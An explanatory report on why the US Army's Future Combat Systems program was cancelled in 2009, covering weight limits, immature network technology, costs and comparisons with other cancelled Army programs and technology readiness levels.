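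Operation Anaconda, in March 2002, had also shown how well fighters could hide from US sensors. That same month, DARPA and the Army chose Boeing and SAIC to lead the next stage of the design. In July 2002 the planners wrote that future opponents would mix with civilians and attack from close by, but they assumed that a brigade able to beat a modern army could also beat a weaker enemy. Insurgents have less firepower than a tank division but are much harder to identify. When the Defense Intelligence Agency reviewed a later version of the requirements, it objected to the assumption about weaker enemies and called the demand for detailed real-time intelligence "insatiable and unrealistic". The requirements writers replied that the review was meant to cover only the program's main performance goals.

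### How wargames became evidence

Many of these ideas came from Army After Next, a series of wargames that the Army began in 1997. Senior officers played out imaginary wars set mostly between 2015 and 2025. Apart from one game about an insurgency in Indonesia, the early games dealt with conventional wars against a strong regional power that would invade a neighbor and then dig in. The designers assumed that US forces had to arrive before the enemy had "set" his defense, and that political leaders would be willing to send in ground troops that early, so the games were bound to make speed look valuable.

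The players also had equipment that nobody had built. Early versions of the future force had several hundred aircraft that could cross oceans, land vertically and deliver armored vehicles behind enemy lines. The V-22, the Marines' tilt-rotor, can lift about five tons vertically. These aircraft would have had to lift a vehicle weighing up to 20 tons and descend through fire from shoulder-launched missiles and light guns, which are easy to hide.

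A wargame can still usefully show what a commander might do with the aircraft and what problems would follow. It cannot show that anyone can build the aircraft, because the organizers give it to the players at the start. The general in charge of Army doctrine rightly wrote in 1998 that the games should bring out "critical issues and challenges". According to RAND, some sponsors nevertheless claimed that the games had validated the concepts. Robert Scales, a retired general, later wrote that the games had taught one lesson about rapid deployment "time and time again", but repeating a game with the same assumptions adds very little evidence.

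The Army also moved up its schedule. The war games had looked 20 to 30 years ahead, and in early 1999 the Army expected to field a new combat vehicle between 2015 and 2020. After Shinseki's speech, it wanted to field the first brigade by the end of the 2000s. Engineers lost up to ten years in which the missing technology might have matured, but the ideas that depended on it stayed much the same.

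### Requirements for a whole brigade

For FCS, the Army started with the brigade. It usually buys equipment one item at a time, with the armor branch asking for a tank and the artillery for a cannon, and learns later whether their radios work together. In January 2002 it set up the Unit of Action Maneuver Battle Lab at Fort Knox, with people from 12 Army schools and centers. The lab wrote a plan for how the brigade would be organized, how it would fight and how its parts would help one another.

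RAND thought this whole-brigade approach was among the most useful things to come out of FCS, and many of the people it interviewed recommended it for future programs. A networked force needs someone to design the connections before the parts. The approach is also a large part of why the researchers judged the Army's intent "largely correct". That judgment seems somewhat generous, since many of their interviewees had worked on the program, and the decision to trade away armor was as much a part of the design as of its execution. But the Army could have kept the whole-brigade approach and built heavier vehicles.

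The lab was much less successful at turning the plan into formal requirements. In September 2001 the Army moved Milestone B from 2006 to 2003, which halved the time to work out concepts and requirements. The lab began drafting in March 2002 and had more than 550 requirements by mid-July. Only seven were top-level goals, and most applied to individual systems. The Army branches that knew those systems best often wrote these requirements directly into the document.

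The tank replacement had to run silently on batteries for eight hours, withstand the initial effects of a nuclear explosion, and make at least 4.1 gallons of water a day for each soldier. Each feature might be useful, but each added weight, and engineers soon found that they could not fit them all into an armored vehicle that a C-130 could carry. If the brigade had been designed as a whole, a separate vehicle could have made the water. But the document required so many features of each vehicle that engineers had little freedom to move a job from one vehicle to another.

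The Army was also supposed to show that it needed the new force. Its analysts compared existing units with the planned brigade, found that the existing units could not do what the brigade would do, and concluded that the Army needed the brigade. They did not ask whether the Army needed these abilities or whether anyone could build a force that had them. The same reasoning would justify almost any imaginary weapon that could do something existing units could not.

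In 2000 the Army Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, found that the technologies were "largely available" for full development to begin in 2006. But the Army now wanted to begin in 2003, and nobody had checked most of the individual requirements. The lab relied on DARPA for that analysis, but DARPA specializes in research and was poorly prepared to do it. Most of the analysis therefore took place after Milestone B, when the Army had already committed itself and some engineers were designing equipment whose requirements were still changing. RAND concluded that the two most important capabilities, transport by C-130 and real-time tactical intelligence, had the weakest technical basis.

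### The C-130 requirement

Planners included the C-130 as a stand-in for the vertical-landing aircraft of the wargames, which they assumed would carry at least as much. In January 2000 DARPA and the Army gave four competing industry teams great freedom to design the new force, but insisted that each vehicle fit inside a C-130 and weigh less than 20 tons when ready to fight. By late 2002 the Army had dropped the long-term funding for the new aircraft. That left the C-130 as the only aircraft for carrying FCS vehicles around a war zone, and it needed an airstrip, which the vertical-landing aircraft would not have.

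Transport experts repeatedly warned that the vehicles would be too heavy. The Army eventually set the weight limit at 19 tons, or 38,000 pounds. In June 2002 a military transport agency calculated that an older C-130 with added armor and reserve fuel could carry no more than 34,000 pounds of cargo when making an assault landing. On a hot day or at a high airfield, a plane carrying 38,000 pounds might have no useful range.

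In August the agency advised the Army to expect each vehicle's weight to grow by 25 percent over its life, as the weight of earlier combat vehicles had. If a 19-ton vehicle gained half that much, a C-130 could carry it only 30 nautical miles in ideal conditions. The next month, the program's own contractors recommended a weight limit of 13.7 or 15.2 tons, depending on where the plane could refuel, for flights of at least 1,000 nautical miles. The Army instead lowered the minimum range, from 750 nautical miles in its August 2002 draft to 500 in its January 2003 draft and 250 in the approved version of April 2003.

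Some officials had a less obvious reason for keeping the limit. Joseph Yakovac, who managed the program from 2001 to 2003, said in 2009 that the vehicle "was never meant to fly inside of a C-130", at least in one piece, and described the limit as a way to keep the weight down. An Army research official had made a similar argument in January 2000, so this was not just an excuse made up after the cancellation. A smaller vehicle can cross more bridges, and three might fit into a C-17. A strict limit also sometimes leads engineers to solutions they would not have looked for otherwise.

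But a deliberately unrealistic target works only if managers are willing to relax it once engineers have done their best. Other planners had taken the weight limit literally. Their plan for how the brigade would fight relied on C-130s landing vehicles, ready to fight, at small airfields close to the enemy, so relaxing the limit meant rewriting the plan. A vehicle two tons over the limit could not take part in that kind of attack, even if it was otherwise good.

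In April 2003 the transport agency reported that the contractors' lowest weight estimate was 22.5 tons, even with the vehicles partly disassembled, and that none of the vehicles could fly in a C-130. The Pentagon's requirements council approved the 19-ton limit the same month, and FCS passed Milestone B in May.

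## 2003–2009: Why Future Combat Systems was cancelled

When FCS passed Milestone B in May 2003, the Pentagon deferred much work to a follow-up meeting in November 2004. The Army still had to submit updated management plans and plans for reducing the risk in most of the critical technologies. The meeting slipped to June 2005. Officials told RAND that by then it was mostly administrative, and nobody used it to reassess whether the technology was ready.

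By then the Army had changed the program. In July 2004 General Peter Schoomaker, Shinseki's successor, restored the systems that the Army had put off a year earlier. He also wanted "spin-outs", finished pieces of FCS that the Army would send to its existing brigades, which were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. The spin-outs took up the time of people who were supposed to be designing the full brigade. A second restructuring followed in January 2007, after Congress had cut the program's budget three years in a row. The Army dropped or deferred four systems and slowed its purchases from two brigades a year, as planned in 2003, to one. The last brigade would get its equipment in 2028 instead of 2017.

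The table combines figures from RAND and GAO, in 2003 dollars except where it says otherwise.

| Date | Army estimate to develop and buy | Independent estimate of development alone | Systems | Lines of software | Initial operating capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | $77.8 billion | $24.8 billion (Army: $18.1 billion) | 14 | 34 million | December 2010 |
| November 2005 | $120.2 billion | $32–44 billion in May 2006 (Army: $26.4 billion) | 18 | No figure | December 2014 |
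| 2007 | $113.2 billion | About $38 billion | 14 | 63 million | August 2015 |
| 2009 | $159.3 billion in 2009 dollars | No figure | 14 | Over 114 million | August 2015 |

The program office attributed at least 90 percent of the 2005 cost increase to the Army's decisions, such as restoring systems and enlarging the brigade. That is probably right, but the Pentagon's independent cost analysts had estimated development costs at 37 percent above the Army's figure before it made any of those decisions. In 2006 they estimated that developing, buying and running the 15 planned brigades would cost $295 billion to $307 billion, while the Army's estimate was $229.5 billion.

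The 2009 figure comes from GAO's 2010 review of the Army's plans after FCS, which gives the original estimate as $89.8 billion in the same dollars. Inflation would raise the 2007 estimate only to about $131 billion. The rest of the increase is either real growth or a difference in how the two estimates were made.

Estimates of how much the Army spent also differ. RAND gives $11.3 billion by December 2007 and about $14 billion at cancellation, while GAO estimated $18 billion. Roosevelt reported in *President's Budget Accelerates FCS Spin Outs, Ends Manned Ground Vehicles* that the Army asked for about $3.1 billion for 2010, much the same as the year before. Adding spending at that rate to RAND's December 2007 figure gives about $16 billion by June 2009 and nearly $17 billion by the end of the fiscal year in September. RAND's figure at cancellation looks a little low, and GAO's may include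 money the Army had committed but not yet paid out. DARPA and the Army had also planned to spend about $600 million on the design between 2000 and 2003. Adding this to GAO's figure gives roughly the $19 billion that some accounts use, though they may have reached it another way.

### How mature the technologies were

Pentagon policy called for every critical technology to reach TRL 6, a prototype tested in relevant conditions, by Milestone B. In 2003 an independent team found that seven of the 31 critical technologies had done so. GAO put the share nearing maturity at 40 percent, still far short of the policy. The Pentagon's research director accepted the team's assessment "with caution" and asked for plans to deal with the other 24.

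The program later divided its list into 54 narrower items and dropped ten of them. RAND's table of ratings shows that 12 of the remaining 44 were at level 6 in 2004, 14 in 2005 and 36 in 2009. The Army had expected all of them to reach that level by 2006. A delay of about three years on most components is not a terrible forecasting error for such ambitious work. But five of the eight technologies still below level 6 in 2009 belonged to the radio network, which the crews of lightly armored vehicles would have relied on to survive.

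Some of the ratings were also less reassuring than they looked. The Army wanted its vehicles to keep watch silently for eight hours on battery power. In 2003 reviewers rated the battery technology at level 5, partly because they expected lithium-ion cells to meet this requirement. The battery pack that fit in the vehicle had about two usable kilowatt-hours, and the electronics drew 50 to 70 kilowatts, so it would have run them for about two minutes. Eight hours would have taken at least 400 kilowatt-hours. The batteries still reached level 6 by 2009, because the rating measured whether the battery worked, not whether it met the Army's requirement.

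The rating of the device for shooting down incoming missiles fell temporarily from 6 to 4.5 between 2004 and 2005, after the program chose a newer, less mature design. Army engineers had an earlier system that had defeated missiles and other threats in nearly 100 demonstrations, but it took up roof space that the vehicle's designers wanted for other equipment. Even a finished device would probably not have stopped the fastest tank rounds, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses.

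### Why the network did not work

FCS vehicles and soldiers were to communicate through the Joint Tactical Radio System (JTRS), a family of radios whose functions came mostly from software. The Warfighter Information Network–Tactical (WIN-T) would connect the brigade to higher headquarters. FCS could not succeed without both, but they were separate programs with many other customers, so either could succeed without meeting the needs of FCS.

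For several years, managers kept engineers on these programs from talking freely to their colleagues on FCS, because they feared that news of technical trouble would reach outsiders. RAND's summary attributes this to the managers of JTRS and WIN-T, while a later chapter attributes it to those of JTRS and FCS. In either case, the people designing the vehicles did not know how the radios were progressing.

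At times FCS depended on more than 100 outside programs. For each connection, engineers had to agree on details such as the plug, the voltage and the data format, but the program had little or no money for this work. By 2009 FCS had explored fewer than half of the interfaces it needed. In March 2007 the manager of WIN-T said the system would not fully support the brigade's intelligence needs until 2018, three years after the first FCS unit was supposed to be ready.

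The hardest problem would have remained even with better cooperation. A cell phone needs to reach only the nearest tower, and cables usually carry the call from there. An FCS brigade would have no towers, so each radio had to relay other radios' messages while all of them moved. A message that makes four hops takes up the airwaves four times, and a route can break when one vehicle drives behind a hill. No theory could predict how much information such a network would carry as it grew. DARPA began a research program to find the basic limits in 2006, three years after the Army committed to building the network. Experts at a RAND conference concluded that the Army would have to proceed by trial and error, with no guarantee of a satisfactory design.

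In 2009 and 2010, testers tried to connect 30 radios in a network. They had trouble setting it up, it carried little data, and many messages failed to arrive. By January 2011, a successor program had demonstrated a network of 29 stationary radios, but a brigade needed about 81. When any soldier moved, soldiers anywhere in the network might lose contact for tens of minutes.

The Army had also wanted software to combine reports from all the sensors into one picture without human help. Engineers judged this infeasible, and the Army lowered the minimum requirement. Sensors would still fill a database, but people would have to work out which reports described the same enemy and which contradicted each other. This required more analysts and added traffic to a network already short of capacity.

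### How the vehicles gained weight

In June 2003, a month after Milestone B, the lightest of the eight manned vehicles weighed 21.5 tons even when stripped for flight, against a limit of 19 tons. More armor required a bigger engine and a stronger suspension, which added more weight. Engineers called this a "death spiral." The Army raised the combat-ready weight limit to 24 tons, then 27.4, then 30, but never officially dropped the requirement that the vehicles fly in a C-130.

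To meet both limits on paper, crews would remove armor, fuel and ammunition before the flight and put them back after landing. The Army originally allowed 30 minutes for this and later allowed four to six hours. It also dropped its plan for the brigade to fight on arrival. A force that needs hours to put its armor back on can't safely land close to the enemy, and landing there had been the main reason for making the vehicles fit into a C-130.

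### What Iraq changed

The plan to shoot first didn't help against roadside bombs. The person who buried the bomb may have left days earlier, leaving the crew nobody to shoot, and sensors can miss the bomb because it doesn't move or use much power. The crew's survival then depends on the vehicle. The Pentagon responded by spending about $25 billion on Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles (MRAPs), heavy trucks whose V-shaped hulls direct a blast outward.

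The original FCS vehicle had a flat bottom 18 inches above the ground. General George Casey, who commanded US forces in Iraq before becoming the Army's chief of staff in 2007, told the Senate in 2009 that the vehicle was "clearly not survivable in this environment". Casey had the Army develop an add-on V-shaped hull in 2008, more than five years after bombs began killing US soldiers in Iraq. His order went straight to the engineers because the officers who wrote the requirements had not considered such a hull.

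Those officers had focused on other threats. Of 19 unclassified changes to the vehicles' protection requirements between 2003 and 2006, ten concerned chemical, biological or nuclear hazards, energy weapons or electronic targeting. Only one dealt with improvised weapons such as Molotov cocktails, and it made protection against them desirable instead of mandatory. The Army also changed its requirement for surviving mines and roadside bombs, but the details are classified, so the public record may understate its response.

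RAND concluded from this experience that intelligence could not replace armor. The evidence is strongest for wars against insurgents, because a buried bomb is much harder to find than a column of tanks. But the Army had said that FCS would dominate every kind of war, and the two wars the Army was fighting at the time were both against insurgents.

### Gates's decision and the Army's defense

Congress had ordered the Pentagon to decide in 2009 whether FCS should continue. In March, GAO concluded that the Army would struggle to justify an unqualified commitment to the program. That June, GAO's Paul Francis testified that FCS had used about 60 percent of its planned development time and money but had reached only the preliminary design stage. The development work that remained is usually the hardest and most expensive.

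Gates acted before the review could take place. In the April 6 announcement he said the vehicles did not reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan, and objected that the plan had no role for the new MRAPs. He also disliked the contractors' fee arrangements. The U.S. Army's account, *Gates address focuses on family, future, funding*, reports that he complained the vehicles still rested on the same basic assumptions as nine years earlier. Before spending "ten years and $90 billion", he wanted to be as sure as possible that the design was right.

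Defense Secretary Robert Gates still wanted new armored vehicles. Government Executive's *Defense chief to tap Army modernization funds for new vehicle program* (2009) reported that he promised the FCS vehicle money to a replacement program, which he hoped to start in fiscal 2011. On June 23, the Pentagon's acquisition chief signed the order that ended FCS as a program.

An FCS brigade's equipment would cost about $8 billion in 2008 dollars, compared with $2.2 billion for an existing heavy brigade. Army program officials expected to recover some of the extra cost through shared parts and lower fuel and repair bills, and estimated that the new brigade would be 11 percent cheaper to run. The Army's own cost office estimated that it would be 21 percent more expensive, mainly because it made different assumptions about supplies and overhauls. Nobody had run an FCS brigade, so neither estimate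 was solid enough to justify nearly quadrupling the purchase price.

The Army also blamed the 2007 cuts on competing budget needs and said they were not the contractors' fault. The program's scores that year seemed to support this, at 100.4 percent on cost and 99.1 percent on schedule, where 100 means that work is going exactly to plan. But managers kept changing the plan. A builder who promises ten houses by June, then revises the promise to three, can finish three and report a perfect score. The scores showed that contractors were keeping up with the latest plan, but they were almost no help in judging whether the Army would get its brigade.

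A better defense was that FCS had been designed for conventional war, which might return. The Army expected to use the equipment for decades, so designing all of it around the insurgents of 2006 would have been rash. This is a good reason not to judge the whole program by Iraq, but it does not excuse the radios or the weight of the vehicles, which would have caused trouble in any war.

### What survived

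The Army built five prototypes of the self-propelled cannon, the most advanced of the manned vehicles. Defense Industry Daily's *Gates Lays Out Key FY 2010 Budget Recommendations* noted that the cannon had strong support in Congress and expected its fate to test the decision. The Army cancelled it along with the other seven vehicles.

Six pieces of equipment went ahead as spin-outs: a small robot for searching buildings, a small drone, two kinds of ground sensor, a missile launcher, and a kit of radios and computers for connecting existing vehicles. In December 2009 the Pentagon approved limited production, although it acknowledged that the equipment was immature, unreliable and not performing as required. GAO thought this repeated one of the main mistakes of FCS. By the time RAND published its study in 2012, the Army had cancelled the drone, both sensors and the missile launcher, while the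 robot was still in production.

Some of the program's less visible results outlasted its equipment. GAO praised the unit the Army had set up to test FCS equipment for finding faults and suggesting design changes. Francis told the Senate that the Army now understood much better what kind of network it needed and what might be feasible.

### Bad forecasts, bad management or a changed war

Iraq gave Gates his clearest argument, but the war's role is easy to overstate. In the spring of 2003, before roadside bombs had become the main threat, every manned vehicle was already over its weight limit and most of the critical technologies were immature. Without the war, FCS would have had more money and perhaps a few more years, but it would still have missed its 2010 deadline. The spin-outs support this view, since most failed even though none depended on trading armor for information.

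The program was badly managed. It hired companies to build major components before engineers had worked out what each component had to do for the brigade, so the components' specifications did not match those of the whole system. About 30 percent of the 560 requirements had no minimum value at Milestone B. Design change requests took six to 18 months, and at one point the program had approved only 17 of 147 proposed changes to the vehicles. When engineers asked for relief from a requirement they could not meet, the Army often told them to work harder.

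Better managers could not have supplied the missing theory of mobile networks or cut a 27-ton vehicle to 19 tons. RAND doubted that more careful engineering at the start would have saved FCS, and suggested that the Army might only have discovered the difficulties sooner and at less cost. That would have saved billions of dollars, but the Army still would not have had the brigade it promised.

The main cause of the cancellation was a bad technical forecast, which the Army made much more expensive by committing to full development three years earlier than it had first planned. The forecast was least accurate about the system as a whole. Most of the individual technologies reached the required level about three years late, but the network meant to connect them was still failing with 30 radios. FCS failed in concept as well as execution, because no network the Army could have built by 2010 would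 have allowed information to replace armor.

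## 1992–2026: The Army's other cancelled programs

FCS was the largest Army program ever cancelled. The table lists eight others, some cancelled before it and some after. The amounts for Crusader, Comanche and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter come from the U.S. Army's *Army Strong* (2011), usually called the Decker-Wagner review, and cover development spending from 1995 to 2009 in 2010 dollars. The other amounts are not adjusted for inflation. The last column is a judgment, since most of these programs had several problems.

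| Program | Ended | Spent | Reason officials gave | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armored Systems Modernization (family of heavy vehicles) | 1992 | No figure | Soviet collapse | Changed threat |
| Crusader (howitzer) | 2002 | $2.8 billion | Unsuited to the new strategy | Changed strategy |
| Comanche (stealthy scout helicopter) | 2004 | $5.9 billion | Better uses for the money, including drones | Changed threat, budget |
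| Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter | 2008 | $0.5 billion | Price per aircraft up about 70 percent | Bad cost estimate |
| Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV) | 2014 | About $0.9 billion in contracts | Budget caps | Requirements, budget |
| Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft (FARA) | 2024 | About $2 billion | Drones and satellites could do the scouting | Changed threat |
| M10 Booker (light tank) | 2025 | Over $1 billion | Too heavy for the light units it was meant for | Requirements |
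| Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS, a soldier's headset) | 2026 | $1.8 billion | Did not meet soldiers' needs | Immature technology |

### Crusader

Crusader began as the artillery piece in the Armored Systems Modernization plan, and the Army kept it when dropping the rest. An automatic loader let a crew of three fire about ten rounds a minute up to roughly 40 kilometers. The Army's existing howitzer, the Paladin, could fire four a minute for a few minutes and had a shorter range. By 2000, a Crusader prototype was firing at a test range in Arizona.

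The howitzer and its ammunition vehicle weighed about 60 tons each, which made them a poor fit for General Shinseki's plan for a force that could fly anywhere in days. Shinseki kept the program but cut the planned purchase from 1,138 howitzers to 480 and had the designers reduce the weight to about 40 tons.

Rumsfeld cancelled it anyway in May 2002 because he thought guided shells and rockets would be more useful to small forces that had to move quickly. He didn't argue that the cannon failed to work. Army officials had sent Congress talking points warning that cancellation would put soldiers at risk, which led to an inspector general's investigation. Congress accepted the decision and put money into a lighter cannon, which became the FCS cannon that Gates cancelled in 2009. The Army then tried a Paladin with a much longer barrel and gave that up in 2024, after the barrels wore out too quickly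 in tests. In October 2026 it received its first Korean-made mobile cannon, less than a year after asking for bids, according to *US Army gets first mobile cannon to replace M777 howitzer, officials say* (Seck, 2026).

Crusader is poor evidence that the Army believes too readily in new technology, because the technology was the program's strong point. It is better evidence that such belief can harm other programs, since Rumsfeld cancelled an existing howitzer partly because he expected better weapons that did not exist yet. The decision was defensible for Iraq and Afghanistan, where troops seldom needed massed artillery. It looks worse after Ukraine, where both armies have fired millions of shells.

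### The Ground Combat Vehicle

The GCV was the replacement Gates had promised for the FCS vehicles. In February 2010 the Army asked companies for an infantry vehicle that would carry a full squad of nine soldiers and protect them about as well as an MRAP. Both requests were reasonable, since the Bradley has room for only seven, which forces squads to split up, and roadside bombs had killed many soldiers in vehicles with thin floors. But seating nine takes a long hull, and armoring a long hull set off the same weight spiral as in the FCS vehicles. One version would have weighed up to 84 tons, more than an Abrams tank and over four times the original limit for an FCS vehicle.

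The Army withdrew its request that August, after a review team advised it to upgrade its existing vehicles or rewrite the requirements. It issued a new request in November. In 2011 GAO questioned how urgently the Army needed the vehicle, how well it had studied the alternatives and whether the schedule was plausible. To deliver the first production vehicle in seven years, the Army would have to finish technology development in two years and engineering in four.

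In 2013 the Congressional Budget Office compared the GCV with three other vehicles. It found that an upgraded Bradley would be more lethal than the GCV, protect its crew about as well and save $19.8 billion, though it would still carry only seven soldiers. Germany's Puma came out best overall and would save $14.8 billion, but it carried only six, so the Army would need five Pumas to replace every four Bradleys. Of the three, only Israel's Namer could carry a full nine-soldier squad. The two companies designing the GCV objected that the analysts had used an outdated version of it. That was a fair objection to the ranking, but the vehicle was still unaffordable. The Army wanted to pay $13 million for each one, while the Pentagon's cost analysts expected $16 million to $17 million. The GCV would have made up a tenth of the Army's combat vehicles and taken 80 percent of the money for modernizing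 them over five years.

The Army ended the program in 2014, when legal caps on spending forced it to choose which programs to fund. Budget cuts were the immediate reason, but a cheaper vehicle might have survived them. Unlike with FCS, the Army had not promised anything exotic. It had learned from FCS that information could not replace armor, but it again required more capabilities in one vehicle than engineers could fit at an acceptable weight.

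### The Decker-Wagner review and the $32 billion

In 2010 the secretary of the Army asked an outside panel why so many programs were failing. Gilbert Decker, a former Army acquisition chief, and Louis Wagner, a retired general, led the panel, which interviewed more than 100 people. It counted 22 major programs that the Army had ended between 1990 and 2010, 15 of them after 2000.

The panel described an "acquisition death spiral" in which planners assume budgets will grow and start more programs than the Army can afford. The officers who write requirements ask for what soldiers want without enough regard for cost or technical risk. The Army and its contractors then understate the risk to win approval, and they skip prototypes to save time. When problems appear, managers stretch the schedule, which raises the cost and gives others time to add requirements. The Army then plans to buy fewer units,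 so each one costs more, and eventually somebody ends the program. In July 2011 the Army said it would adopt 63 of the panel's recommendations (Lopez, 2011, *Army to implement 63 Decker-Wagner acquisition recommendations*).

The figure people remember comes from Bloomberg's *Army Spent Over $32 Billion On Canceled Programs Since 1995* (2011), which attributed the spending to 22 programs. The sum is right, but attributing it to 22 programs is a little inaccurate. The panel's cost table adds up to $32.3 billion in 2010 dollars for 1995 to 2009, but it has only 14 rows. Four of the 22 programs are missing because, according to a note, they ended before 1995. Five others were parts of FCS, which has a single row. The note also lists the Wolverine, a bridge-laying vehicle, as missing, although it has its own row. Counting FCS and the Wolverine once each leaves 17 separate failures.

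FCS accounts for $19.0 billion of the total, or 59 percent, which may be another source of the $19 billion figure often quoted for it. FCS, Comanche, Crusader and the tank-hunting submunition for ATACMS together account for 91 percent. The total is too low in other respects, because it leaves out early research, purchases and everything the Army spent before 1995. As a result, it includes only $34 million for the Armored Gun System, a light tank that the Army dropped in 1996.

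The panel also wrote that cancelled programs took about 25 percent of the Army's development money each year even without FCS. Its own table supports this only for 1995 to 2002. Without FCS, the share was 13.5 percent over the whole 15 years and about 2.5 percent from 2005 to 2009, when FCS was at its height. The later figure is probably too low, because the table could not include programs cancelled after 2010. FCS was also taking up money that the Army might have spent on other programs that would have failed.

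A separate Pentagon tally also includes 22 programs, but it covers all the services. Inside Defense reported that the services had spent at least $58 billion on those programs over two decades, more than half of it on Army programs.

### How many of the failures came from immature technology

The reasons in official records are little help in sorting the causes of the cancellations. The most common were "change in priorities" and "affordability", and panel members who had worked on the programs found that the records sometimes contradicted what they knew.

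IVAS is the clearest case of immature technology since FCS. The headset was supposed to lay maps, targets and night vision over a soldier's view, but soldiers who tried early versions complained of headaches and nausea. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) counts three attempts in eight years, none of which gave soldiers a usable system. Nearly 10,000 headsets are going into storage. *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (Seck, 2026) described the move as the end of the program, though the Army plans a new one with a similar purpose.

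The Army made nearly the opposite mistake with its two scout helicopters, Comanche and FARA, by expecting too little of a rival technology. It spent roughly $8 billion on them, then decided each time that drones could do much of the work. A threat can also return after a cancellation. In 2011 the Army gave up SLAMRAAM, a ground launcher for an air defense missile, and General Peter Chiarelli told senators that the technology would be "on the shelf" if the threat grew, according to the U.S. Army's *Army harvests technology from canceled programs*. Since late 2022 Ukraine has defended its cities with a Norwegian system that fires the same family of missile.

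Loren Thompson, a defense industry consultant quoted by the Press Herald, blamed complexity, saying that any system of systems is "probably too complicated". That explanation fits FCS well, but Crusader, the GCV and the Booker were single vehicles. The Booker's problem was its weight. The Army wanted a light tank for its infantry but approved one of about 42 tons, too heavy for many of the bridges and aircraft those troops use.

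Of the nine programs, only FCS and IVAS failed mainly because the technology was immature, but they account for about 60 percent of the money, almost all of it for FCS. Overselling probably contributed to more of the failures. The panel named underestimated technical risk as a common cause, and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, a modified civilian aircraft, shows that sellers can be far too optimistic about the price of a technology that already works. A careful official would learn from this list to distrust the Army's cost estimates and requirements at least as much as its engineers' promises.

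### The programs that worked, and the base rate

The Army also had successes, which a list of cancellations can obscure. It fielded the Stryker within a few years, along with HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher that fits inside a C-130 and fires rockets the Army already had. It also turned the computers of Task Force XXI into Blue Force Tracker, which showed commanders where friendly units were during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

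The Javelin antitank missile had problems much like those of FCS. Engineers could not build an effective missile within the original weight limit, and the heat-sensing chip in the winning design proved too hard to manufacture. The Army relaxed the limit, and the finished weapon still weighed less than 50 pounds. The Army could also switch to another chip supplier, because one of its laboratories and DARPA had been funding research on making such chips. A program could therefore survive immature technology if the Army had an alternative and was willing to change the requirement.

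*Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations* (McNicol 2017), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, gives the best estimate of how often programs fail. Of the 312 major programs it covers, which entered full development between 1965 and 2009, the Pentagon cancelled 58, or 19 percent. The Army had the highest rate of any service at 23 percent (18 of 77), compared with 16 percent for the Air Force and 14 percent for the Navy. These differences are small enough to be chance. The study includes only 77 Army programs, so the Army's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 34 percent.

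Falling procurement budgets predicted cancellations better than cost overruns did. In the 14 years when those budgets were falling sharply, 1986 to 1994 and 2009 to 2013, the Pentagon cancelled 32 programs, more than two a year. In the other 38 years it cancelled 26. McNicol could estimate growth in unit cost for 25 of the cancelled programs, and only ten had grown by 50 percent or more, while 43 programs with growth that large were completed. The figures for cancelled programs are probably too low, because their last reports came out before the programs ended. The effects of tight budgets and bad programs are also hard to separate, since an official who has to cut something will usually look for the weakest program first.

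As a starting estimate, the Pentagon will cancel about one in five major programs after Milestone B, and the Army perhaps slightly more. This estimate excludes programs that ended earlier, such as the GCV, and counts a program as a success if troops received even a few working units. It also combines simpler programs, such as truck-mounted rockets, with ones as ambitious as FCS, which surely had a higher risk of cancellation. Delay is much more common than cancellation. The Decker-Wagner panel found that 68 percent of the 40 Army programs it examined ran late, by an average of 2.1 years.

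Other services have had recent failures as large as most of the Army's. GAO reports that in April 2026 the Space Force gave up on a new ground control system for GPS after spending 13 years and more than $7 billion on it.

### Futures Command and the XM30

In 2018 the Army created Army Futures Command in Austin, Texas, partly to stop such failures. The Decker-Wagner panel had complained that requirements passed from office to office, and that those for the largest programs took an average of 15 months to approve. The command brought many of the people who wrote requirements together with researchers and engineers. Its record was mixed. FARA failed, but the Army received its first Precision Strike Missiles, the successor to ATACMS, in 2023.

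In October 2025 the Army merged Futures Command with its training command. According to *LaNeve to industry* (Sampson, 2026), one part became the Futures and Concepts Command, which the Army renamed the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command in October 2026. Futures Command had lasted seven years, too short to show whether it could take a major vehicle from first idea to fielding.

Its longest-running test is the XM30, the Army's fourth program to replace the Bradley, after Armored Systems Modernization, FCS and the GCV. The first competition failed in 2020 because only one company had met the terms, so the Army started again with looser requirements. In 2023 it chose General Dynamics and American Rheinmetall to build competing prototypes, and both had delivered vehicles by early September 2026 (Singsit, 2026, *Rheinmetall and GDLS deliver first XM30 prototypes to US Army*). By October the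 Army had prototypes at Aberdeen Proving Ground and Fort Hood and had changed its test plans (Tegler, 2026, *Test Plans Change, Small Distinctions Emerge Between XM30 Bradley Replacement Prototypes*). Soldiers were trying out Rheinmetall's version that month, and the Army was approaching a choice between the two companies (Ceder, 2026, *The Lynx XM30 is making its case*).

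## 1999–2026: Tests of technical maturity before money is committed

NASA devised technology readiness levels (TRLs) in the 1970s to track how close a new technology was to being usable. In 1999 GAO urged the Pentagon to use them more widely, because it had found weapons programs tended to run late and over budget when they began with technology that did not work yet. The Pentagon endorsed the scale in 2001. Two years later, officials let FCS pass Milestone B even though most of its critical technologies had been rated below the required level.

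### The nine levels

The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) defines each level by what developers have demonstrated. The table applies the levels to an invented example, a missile seeker that finds tanks by their heat.

| TRL | What developers have shown | The seeker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Physicists publish measurements of a crystal that reacts to infrared light |
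| 2 | A possible use | Engineers calculate that a chip made from the crystal could detect a warm tank |
| 3 | The critical function works | A single detector in a laboratory responds to heat about as predicted |
| 4 | Components work together in a laboratory | Detector, lens and computer follow a simulated tank on a bench |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | The seeker tracks real tanks while an aircraft carries it under a wing |
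| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | The seeker works aboard a prototype missile in flight |
| 7 | A prototype works in an operational environment | A nearly final missile, fired from its planned launcher, hits moving tanks on a test range |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | The production design works in heat, cold, dust and smoke |
| 9 | The finished system works in missions | Troops use the missile successfully in combat or realistic trials |

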